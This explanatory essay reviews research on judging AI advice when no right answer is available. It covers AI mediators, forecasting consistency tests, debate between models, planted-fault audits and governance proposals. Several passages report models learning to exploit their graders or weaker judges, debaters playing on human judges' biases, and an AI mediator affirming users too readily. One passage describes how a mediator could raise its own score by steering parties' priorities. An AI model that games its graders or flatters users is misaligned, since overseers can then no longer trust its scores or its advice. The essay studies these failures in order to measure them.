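A trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population had similar results. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, for example, while views on Brexit did not change. These shifts don't show that people reached better-informed views. The machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

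### Vague wording, minorities and false consensus

A common worry is that a system seeking endorsement will write vaguely. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may win wide support without settling anything.

Michiel Bakker, one of the lead researchers on the Habermas Machine, has since helped to test this. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a varied set of readers whether a text permits each of several specific cases. If a share x of the readers' judgments is "yes", the case scores:

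Disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

A case that divides readers evenly scores 1, and one on which 90% agree scores 0.36. A text's ambiguity is its average score across all cases. Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to win broader support, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement rather than persuade opponents.

This is some evidence against the worry, but language models played the readers. It also covers only ordinary statements, not the extreme ones that a mediator trained heavily to win endorsement might produce. The machine's developers share part of this concern. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

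They suggest working in layers instead. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and then across the clusters. People could check the statement at every layer. But a view held by two people at every table could drop out at the first layer, and the later layers would start from statements that omit it.

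In the 2024 experiments, the group statements gave minority views at least proportional weight on average. The researchers placed each opinion and group statement on a scale between "yes" and "no", then estimated how much weight each side had in the statements. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their estimated weight was 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

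*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this finding holds only on average, so it doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. The voting rule doesn't either. Suppose four people rate statement P at 7 out of 7 and a fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement Q at 5. P wins by four votes to one and has the higher average rating, at 5.8. A rule that maximises the rating of the least satisfied person would choose Q. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, but endorsement scores can't show which is fairer.

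Other critics doubt that endorsement shows real agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises work by Volpe, Palomo Hernández and Oleart, who warn of shallow consensus that ignores conflicts of values. They want participants to be able to trace and challenge how a statement uses their contributions. Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

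In the 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret, because someone who disagrees with the statement but thinks the process was fair can give it the same rating as someone who agrees. The participants' survey responses are better evidence against false consensus. In two-thirds of rounds, people said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did.

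Zaghouani proposes regenerating a statement without one person's contribution to see what that contribution changed. He would also score statements on both endorsement and how well they cover minority views. His coverage score measures similarity between texts, so a system could raise it by repeating a minority's phrases without including any concession to their views.

The participants also never talk to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. The machine's developers accept that a lack of trust between participants could make an agreed policy harder to carry out, a problem that neither endorsement nor group agreement would reveal.

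### A dispute over a basketball jersey

A more recent experiment, Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), measured both how often people settled and how much the settlements were worth. In it, 164 people each played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. They argued about a refund, the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and apologies. Some pairs had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none.

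| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The impasse rate was 10.7 points lower with the AI mediator than with a human one, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 30 points lower to 8 points higher. A study would need about 340 disputes per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 10.7 points, and about 800 per group for the smaller gap between the AI mediator and no mediator. The human mediators were novices, so the result provides little evidence about professionals.

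To measure value, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the issues before the dispute. The two sides earned more joint points with the AI mediator than with human mediators when their priorities differed most, which is when trades are possible, though the evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.056). The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators, which might explain the gain. An AI mediator might therefore help people reach better agreements even if it doesn't help them agree more often.

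However, every dispute that ended in a walk-away scored zero, so joint points also partly measure how often the parties agreed. If every deal were worth 120 points, the impasse rates alone would produce averages of 63 for the AI mediator and 50 for the human mediators. Hale and Gratch could separate the agreement rate from the value of the deals by also reporting the points for completed deals alone. That comparison would also be flawed, because a mediator who settles more of the difficult disputes may end up with lower-value deals.

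Giving walking away a score of zero also undervalues it. On average, sellers assigned 38.9 points to refusing a refund and 15.7 to keeping their own review posted. In the story, a seller who walks away pays no refund and keeps her review up, which together are worth 54.6 points, although the participant playing her lost the bonus.

The same figures show that joint points reveal little about fairness. The average seller gave 30.3 points to having the buyer's review removed and 15.1 to receiving an apology. The buyer's priorities were fixed at 57 points for a refund, 16 for removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own review posted and 13 for an apology. If the seller gives a full refund, the buyer removes its review and both apologise, those terms give the buyer 70 points and the average seller 45.4.

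| What happens to the seller's review | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| She removes it | 86.0 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| She keeps it posted | 70.0 | 61.1 | 131.1 |

The joint totals are almost identical, but the seller ends up worse off than with no deal if she removes her review, and better off if she keeps it. A test of mediators should therefore report each side's gain over no deal as well as the joint total.

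Even these points are approximate. Participants ranked their priorities again after the dispute, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58. Some people may have learned during the argument what mattered to them, while others may have adjusted their priorities to fit the result.

### Surveys and simulated parties

Some studies of AI mediation stop before any negotiation takes place. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested an AI system that prepares people for mediation. Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked to the AI system for 8 to 10 minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. Because the students never negotiated, the study can't show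 whether either kind of preparation would have led to a better settlement.

During preparation, the AI system affirmed what the student had said 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 percent for the human mediators. After talking to the AI system, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important on average (+0.20 on a five-point scale), whereas after talking to a human, they rated them as less important (−0.36). People who come to care more about every issue have less to trade, so an agreeable mediator could raise confidence while making a good settlement harder to reach.

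Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less and challenge vague answers. In a second study with 22 students, its affirmation rate fell to 16.8 percent, but the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, the loss of significance could be due to chance. It could also mean that people trust a mediator less when it challenges them, as often happens with personal advice. If so, a developer who trained the system on trust ratings might undo the improvement.

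The system also inferred the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error 36 percent smaller. A mediator needs this skill to find trades, and a developer can check the inferences against what the students report.

In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) used language models to play the parties as well as the mediator in negotiations based on Harvard training materials, and had GPT-4.1 score how far the parties agreed after each turn. When the parties were competitive, consensus rose by 10.7 points with a mediator designed to be socially intelligent, compared with 6.8 points without a mediator. When the parties tended to avoid conflict, consensus rose by 13.3 points with that mediator and 17.5 without one.

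GPT-4.1 also rated how well each intervention addressed the problems in the discussion. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with how much consensus improved over the next few turns, and consensus often fell after a highly rated intervention. Liu and colleagues suggest that good mediators sometimes have to bring hidden disagreements into the open. If so, training a mediator on immediate consensus would teach it to leave them hidden. But the ratings may instead be poor. The experiment didn't measure the value of the final settlements, so it can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could estimate that value in a future version, because the simulated parties began with explicit rankings of the options.

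*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 Chinese civil disputes. A mediation counted as successful if every simulated party accepted the solution.

| How all parties behaved | Success rate | Satisfaction (0–100) | Litigation risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the other side's interests first | 97% | 53 | 17 |
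| Looked for solutions that suit everyone | 99% | 61 | 19 |
| Put their own interests first | 11% | 35 | 64 |

Parties who put the other side first almost always accepted the solution but were not very satisfied with it, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "surface-level consensus". A success rate alone would hardly distinguish these parties from those who looked for solutions that suit everyone.

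A language model estimated the risk that each dispute would end up in court, and its estimates were lowest for parties who had put the other side first. This may be right, since such people might also be reluctant to sue, but only court records from real disputes could confirm it. Satisfaction was also hard for outsiders to judge. When legal experts rated it in 50 of the simulated cases, their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

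### When mediated agreements fail

Research on human mediators gives a further reason not to rely on agreement rates. Kyle Beardsley (2008) found in *Agreement without Peace?* that mediation in international crises helped the parties reach agreements and keep the peace at first, but that this benefit faded with time. One explanation is that a powerful mediator can use aid or threats to make a deal attractive, and the parties have less reason to keep it once the mediator turns to other matters.

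The comparison is difficult because mediators often get involved in the hardest crises, which might have flared up again anyway. But that can't easily explain why mediated settlements did well at first. An AI mediator usually has no aid to offer and no army behind it, so it may avoid this problem, but the goodwill that follows a well-run session could still fade.

The earlier study *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley and colleagues, 2006) compared mediators who used such leverage with those who mainly helped the parties communicate. Leverage did most to produce formal agreements, while help with communication did most to reduce tensions permanently. Ranking mediators by agreements alone would therefore tend to favour a style that does less for lasting peace.

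Everyday disputes show a similar gap. In *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, Pruitt, Peirce and colleagues (1993) interviewed people who had used community mediation centres, straight after the session and again several months later. The quality of the agreement did not predict whether the parties would keep to it or get on better afterwards. Long-term success was more common when the parties had worked on the problem together and when the person facing the complaint felt that the hearing had been fair. So some of what people say after a session can help predict long-term success, but the questions need to cover more than overall satisfaction.

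Settlement rates also depend on which disputes a mediator takes. Suppose an average mediator settles 80 percent of easy disputes and 30 percent of hard ones, while a better mediator settles 90 percent of easy disputes and 40 percent of hard ones. If four-fifths of the average mediator's cases are easy, she settles 70 percent overall. If four-fifths of the better mediator's cases are hard, he settles 50 percent. An AI mediator that handles routine complaints could look better than a human expert for the same reason.

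### Testing for value and durability

To make the comparison fair, researchers could randomly assign real disputes, such as small claims or quarrels between neighbours, to an AI mediator, a trained human mediator or no mediator. Before each session, someone other than the mediator would privately ask the parties how much each issue mattered to them and what they expected to happen without a deal. The researchers could then calculate each side's gain and compare the two sides' combined points with the highest total available. In the example of X and Y, an equal split achieves only 62.5 percent of that total.

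To check whether an agreement is informed, researchers could show each party a dozen situations that might arise and ask what the text requires in each. If both sides have signed but give opposite answers, they have only postponed their dispute. Dong and colleagues' formula could turn the answers into a score, with the parties as the readers.

Measuring durability requires a follow-up after a year or more, and the count should include every dispute the mediator received. Suppose an AI mediator settles 70 percent of its disputes and 60 percent of those settlements last a year, while a human mediator settles 55 percent and 85 percent of those last. The AI settles more disputes, but only 42 percent of its disputes are still settled after a year, compared with about 47 percent for the human.

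Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If 20 percent of agreements fail within a year under one mediator and 30 percent under another, researchers need about 290 agreements from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At a settlement rate of 60 percent, that means about 480 disputes per mediator. They should also compare agreements of the same age, since newer ones have had less time to fail.

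How long an agreement lasts is an imperfect measure of its quality. A tenant may keep to unfair terms because she can't afford to go to court, and two businesses may sensibly replace a good contract when prices change. Researchers who use this measure would therefore also need to record why agreements ended and ask the parties whether they would accept the same terms again.

Developers will be tempted to train mediators on joint points, because a session produces a score within an hour, while durability takes years to measure. The points would then become a target too. If the mediator itself asked the parties about their priorities, it could raise its score by persuading them to care less about whatever they were going to lose. Collecting the priorities before the session removes the easiest way to do this. Asking the parties again months later, without the mediator, would help show whether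 they still value what they gained.

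## Detecting unsound judgment without the right answer

Following up on a mediated settlement takes a year or more, and the minister's treaty forecast can't be checked for five years. Developers want to know sooner whether training has improved a model's judgment, so they often have another grader score its work. This check fails if both graders miss the same errors.

Suppose each grade has three parts:

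Training grade = quality + shared bias + first grader's own error
Test grade = quality + shared bias + second grader's own error

When the model's memos become 10 points better, both grades rise by 10, but they can rise just as much if the memos only become better at triggering the shared bias, for example by sounding more decisive. The developer therefore can't tell from the grades whether the model has really improved or has learned hollow judgment, meaning advice that scores well with its grader but does no better than a simple baseline.

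Adding graders of the same kind doesn't help, because they share the bias, and their agreement isn't very reassuring. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 95 percent of their verdicts about one model's forecasts. But most verdicts were "no match", and the paper's chance-corrected agreement score of 0.538 implies that the judges would have agreed about 89 percent of the time by chance. A useful test needs evidence that does not depend on the training grader's opinion.

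### Probabilities that must fit together

Logic can supply some of that evidence. Suppose the model gives the treaty an 80 percent chance of surviving five years and, when asked separately, a 30 percent chance of collapsing in that time. At least one answer is wrong. If the model will buy tickets that pay $1 at prices matching its probabilities, a bettor can sell it a survival ticket for 80 cents and a collapse ticket for 30 cents. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor collects $1.10, pays $1 and keeps 10 cents whether or not the treaty survives.

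*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds ten tests on this idea and measures each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee. One test covers conditional forecasts. If the minister has a 50 percent chance of insisting on inspections, and the treaty has a 90 percent chance of surviving if she does, the chance of both must be 45 percent. In the simplest test, the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to about 100 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed it on more than half of the questions.

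Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between total violations and the Brier score was 0.62 on one set of questions and 0.49 on another. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with those Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may exist because stronger models do better at most things. Results also varied widely between tests, with a correlation of 0.92 for the conditional test on one set and −0.36 for the test of opposites on the other.

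A forecaster can pass all ten tests and still be useless. Suppose half of all treaties are stable, with a 95 percent chance of lasting five years, and half are fragile, with a 55 percent chance. One forecaster always states the base rate of 75 percent. Another can tell the two kinds apart but overstates the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points.

| Forecaster | Stable treaty: survives / collapses | Fragile treaty: survives / collapses | Total | Expected Brier score |
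|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 100% | 0.188 |
| Informed but inconsistent | 95% / 15% | 55% / 55% | 110% | 0.153 |

The forecaster who fails the test of opposites every time is a better adviser to the minister than the base-rate forecaster, who is perfectly coherent but can tell her nothing about her own treaty.

### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

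A sound reasoner's later belief should not be predictable from the first one. If an adviser knows that an hour's thought will leave him surer of his opening view, he should already be surer of it, or he should distrust the hour's thought. Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by recording how a model's stated belief changes as it reasons, and fitting a line across many questions:

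Change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be close to zero for a sound reasoner. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a belief of 80 percent rises to 83 percent on average and a belief of 20 percent falls to 17 percent, so the model tends to become more confident in the side it already favored.

A study by He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, disputes about values from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o estimated each model's belief at each step from its reasoning. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on disputes about values, which have no checkable answer. These figures are for a single step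 of reasoning, so the drift can add up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the average.

On forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. He et al. could not show the same link for conference decisions on papers, perhaps because those decisions are noisy. So the evidence that the score tracks accuracy comes from forecasting, where developers need the score least because they can check forecasts against outcomes.

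A high score also doesn't show whether the initial or final belief was at fault. Suppose a model first forecasts 60 percent for events that happen 80 percent of the time and 40 percent for events that happen 20 percent of the time. After reasoning, it moves to 80 and 20 percent. Its M is 2, which is very high, although its final forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A model that looks up the base rate for each kind of question and never updates it has an M of zero.

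### Predicting what skilled forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts against other people's judgment instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth has a reason to do the same.

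In a test of the incentive, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The matching group's central estimates were about as accurate as the accuracy group's, and both groups beat the lottery group. On a measure that covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03).

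Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimate how 13 COVID-19 policies would change the number of American deaths. No outcome can settle such questions, so comparing the teams' estimates is an attractive method for a minister deciding whether to insist on inspections. But agreement between the teams can't show that they were right.

The main weakness of scoring forecasters against another group's median is that both groups can make the same error. Suppose a forecaster has read an untranslated report and now gives the treaty a 50 percent chance, but expects the other group's median to be 80 percent. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects to lose 0.09 for reporting her own estimate and nothing for reporting 80 percent. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of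 finding the report, all of them will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time. Fifty copies of one model that search in the same way could all miss it as often as 90 percent of the time.

Forecasters can also settle on the same easy answer, such as the base rate, since nobody gains by being the only one to answer differently. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone knows at least one participant will put in the effort. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls their results very promising but leaves open whether the method works as well outside the study's set-up.

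### When debate helps the judge

In a debate, an opponent with a reason to find the mistake supplies the extra evidence. Early results depended on whether the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the relevant text (recounted in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges could see everything the debaters could, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the question on their own.

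*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on programming and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect with two pairs of models, whose judges checked far less once a critic had spoken and treated the criticism as evidence in itself. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. A developer can therefore test beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing right answers, at least on problems with known answers.

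Carro and colleagues tested debates about little-known science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Questioning a single adviser who argued for one side left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 48.8 percent.

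Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. When the judges started without any implanted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after a debate, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Going from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any procedure. Using a mix of models mattered more than adding judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in seven-judge panels drawn from different models, while accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven copies of one model. In the panels of copies, outvoted judges gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one.

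A debater can exploit common biases in human judges, as one did in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Only 13 of the judges' 194 written explanations alluded to a bias, and the judges who wrote those 13 still sided with that debater 62 percent of the time, about as often as the other judges. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with the debater in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to rely on.

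### Questions with planted answers

A developer can test a grader by giving it work with known faults. For the treaty, someone could take 200 sound memos and add an invented inspection report or a misleading base rate to half of them. The grader then marks all 200 without being told which ones were altered. If the faulty memos score as well as the sound ones, the grader is missing those faults, and a second round after training would show whether the model has begun to exploit this. The test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

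Planted forecasting questions can test the adviser too. Questions about old treaties would work if the model had never read how they ended, but that is hard to guarantee. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. They run a simulation to a certain point, give the model a written report and ask what will happen next. They then rerun the world 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers, so that luck in a single outcome doesn't affect the score. If a city falls in 700 of the runs, its true chance was about 70 percent, and a forecast of 80 percent gets a penalty of (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01.

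Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on forecasting questions about the strategy game Freeciv. On questions whose true probability was between 5 and 95 percent, no model did as well as a base-rate rule that copied frequencies from other games. The best model's average penalty was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the rule. When the researchers revealed a relevant fact, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

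The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had not seen the other games, received a report rather than the full state of the game, and mostly ran on their lowest reasoning settings. But in a simulated epidemic, a standard set of equations that used only the report beat 17 of the 24 models, so better forecasts were possible from the same information.

Simulations can also reveal models' errors about real events. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, they did so 56 percent of the time when models forecast 150 turns ahead, and in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, they did so 82 percent of the time when models forecast 20 weeks ahead. The benchmark's ranking of models agrees closely with Metaculus's FutureEval (a correlation of 0.90) but only weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). None of the simulated worlds contains anything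 much like a parliament or an arms inspector, so a model could do well in all of them and still misjudge the treaty.

### Auditing a random sample later

When the right answer will eventually arrive, an auditor can store each forecast with the evidence available that day, set the rules for deciding the outcome, and check a random sample once the deadlines pass. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) designs such a record for strategic advice. It breaks a plan into steps, each with a probability, a cost and a condition for giving up, and fixes the rule for judging success in advance. It also allows for the later answer to be only a proxy or to remain unresolved.

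The sample has to be random because a company that picks its own cases will tend to pick successes. A small sample can reveal a common fault. If 5 percent of memos contain a serious error that hindsight would expose, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those memos.

An audit can show which quick tests were worth trusting, though it comes too late to fix the model and can't show the result of the choice the minister rejected. Paleka, Sudhir and their co-authors prepared for such an audit in 2024 by building 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can record which models pass the checks now and, once the questions resolve, see whether those models were also more accurate.

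### When a test becomes a training target

Once a developer rewards a model for passing one of these tests, passing may become weaker evidence of sound judgment. There is more evidence of this for consistency tests than for the others. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

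In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got better results by also training on outcomes. GPT-5.1 first forecast each ForecastBench question along with several logically related ones. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised the numbers. Its training rewarded accuracy on resolved questions, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

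| Version | Brier score | Failures to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the consistency reward did not reduce accuracy, and the perfectly consistent version was the least accurate of the four. The reward did make the forecasts more consistent, which is useful to a minister who has to act on several at once. These comparisons don't include a model trained on consistency alone, which is all a developer could do for questions that never resolve. Such a model could get a perfect consistency score by giving only base rates.

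He et al. suggest turning the Martingale Score into a training objective but leave that to future work. The easiest way for a model to satisfy this objective would be to always end its reasoning with the belief it started with. The evidence for reciprocal scoring also doesn't show how well it would work in training, because its trial involved people answering one survey, not a model optimised over thousands of steps to match a panel.

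Debate has worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared it with ordinary training on an AI grader's verdicts. Under ordinary training, accuracy collapsed as the model learned to exploit the grader, while debate training reached a higher peak and stayed there for many steps. This stability matters for work like the minister's, where a developer can't see when to stop training. But debate training's accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieved, and nobody knows whether the benefit carries over to questions without such answers. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

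Test questions are harder to train for when they are hidden. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of test tasks gives a developer no reason to improve on the tasks it omits. Drawing tasks at random from a private set gives the developer a reason to improve on those tasks too, provided it thinks they might come up. But each round of testing reveals some of the private set. In their model, the upper limit on the resulting harm grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks, that fraction is 9 percent after 100 tasks have been revealed and 50 percent after 1,000. Evaluators can counter this by continually adding new kinds of task.

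Developers can also make a hidden test less reliable by using it to choose which version of an adviser to release. They then need new planted memos, with different faults, to test the version they chose.

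## What governance plans assume about AI judgment

Some proposals for governing advanced AI rely on AI systems to advise leaders, help states bargain or improve public debate. Each requires the system to be right about something that people can't easily check, so they could mistake its good writing for good judgment.

### Advisers who warn leaders off a race

*Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* makes the most ambitious proposal. Goldhaber thinks that listening to AI advisers could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable successors and progress becomes too fast to control.

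Goldhaber assumes that people trust AI advisers, and that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods to find out what is true. The advisers also need to share enough of those methods for people to trust one another's advisers. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers will warn against it, and people can act on the warning together. In one of his two scenarios, almost everyone has an adviser and knows that everyone else is getting the same warning, so a large majority turns against the race. In the other, advisers help governments understand the strategic situation, including each side's temptation to sabotage the other's AI systems, and suggest ways to verify an agreement.

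Sound judgment matters most when the adviser decides whether to warn. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 30 percent chance that continuing the race would be disastrous. If her adviser would warn her in 90 percent of dangerous situations and 10 percent of safe ones, a warning should raise her estimate to 79 percent. If it would warn equally often in both, perhaps because it has learned that she likes caution, a warning should leave her estimate at 30 percent. The two advisers could give identical warnings, and nobody can measure their error rates because there has never been an intelligence explosion.

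Goldhaber acknowledges this gap, writing that he takes good answers "as a given" and that it may be too hard to check whether the advice is wise. He also worries about flattery, about AI companies' incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and about groups that falsely advertise their AI as truthful. He opposes building advisers to argue for a pause, since nobody would have reason to trust an adviser if its makers had chosen its conclusion in advance.

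Shared methods help people coordinate, but AI advisers built in similar ways may share mistakes, as AI graders do. Governments could then all race ahead because every adviser had said that doing so was safe.

The plan also needs good advice on both sides. Suppose two governments get 4 points each if both pause and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A government does better by pausing if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will pause, so a shared warning can help. But if one side's adviser persuades its leaders that racing alone is worth 5 points, they will race whatever the other side does. The other government then does better by racing too, however good its own advice is.

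### Tools that help states bargain

With Forethought's coordination tools, the parties would first give a secure AI system information they would never give each other. The system would look for a deal that benefits both sides, then help monitor whether they keep to it. In the treaty case, it might read both states' weapons records and report only whether the states comply.

Finding terms that fit the stated priorities is largely calculation. The system needs judgment to recognise when a state's instructions don't serve its interests, or when terms that look good today will give one side a reason to cheat later.

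Monitoring also requires judgment, because violations are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 sites is violating the treaty, and the system detects 99 percent of violations but also flags 1 percent of compliant sites. It will raise about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. Someone has to decide which alarm justifies an accusation, and a false accusation could end the treaty. Inspectors can often visit a suspicious site, though, so developers can find out whether an alarm was right much sooner than they can check a five-year forecast.

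In its sketches of *defense-favoured coordination tech*, Forethought warns that these tools could also do significant harm. For example, a system that helps two states find a bargain could help them collude against a third. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which of the tools are best.

### Tools for public debate

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes ways to help the public work out what to believe. Some tools would add context to misleading posts, flag persuasive but misleading sentences, or trace claims to their sources. Others would show how reliable a speaker's past statements have been, or test AI systems for bias and manipulation. Forethought hopes that people would then have more reason to be honest, public debate would improve, and society would make fewer mistakes as AI advances. The goal of a broader version of this plan is a society that reasons and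 cooperates well enough not to destroy itself, and some supporters think this might deserve higher priority than technical AI safety work.

These tools need different amounts of judgment. A reader can check whether a quotation matches its source, but it is much harder to decide whether an accurate sentence is misleading. Forethought's context notes would be those that a large proportion of readers find helpful, which is another approval signal. Track records cover only claims people can already check, so a commentator who predicts only the obvious will look reliable.

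A commenter on Forethought's newsletter expects AI to help more by doing far more clerical checking and tracing than by having deeper insights. If so, this plan depends less on AI judgment than it appears to. But the commenter also suspects motivation is the larger problem. People who feel threatened often repeat claims to show loyalty to their side, and a tool that traces sources won't necessarily make them care whether the claims are true.

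Critics of the broader plan compare it to the internet, which also looked like a way to improve coordination but has had mixed results. They also worry that society could split into a few mutually hostile groups that each cooperate well internally but are wrong about something important.

### Adoption, agreements and benchmark scores

Leaders already ask AI systems for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on running the country (Min, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, 2025). In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates launched an AI adviser for its Cabinet, which Al Amir links to faster, more accurate and more efficient decisions (*Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). Later that month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with a platform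 of AI agents (The National, *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting*, 2026). A government can easily measure how fast it makes decisions, but to measure their accuracy it has to find out what the right decisions were.

Diplomats also use these systems. In ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), the Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev describes asking an AI system to draft an agreement and then to make it reflect Russia's position more fully. He adds that people must always check the result. A draft can satisfy the side that requested it and still be harder for the other side to accept, so the first side's approval is a poor measure of the draft's value in a negotiation. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes tools that the company ComplexChaos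 tried with climate negotiators in Bonn. It quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the approach improves negotiation outcomes, but OpenAI supplies the models.

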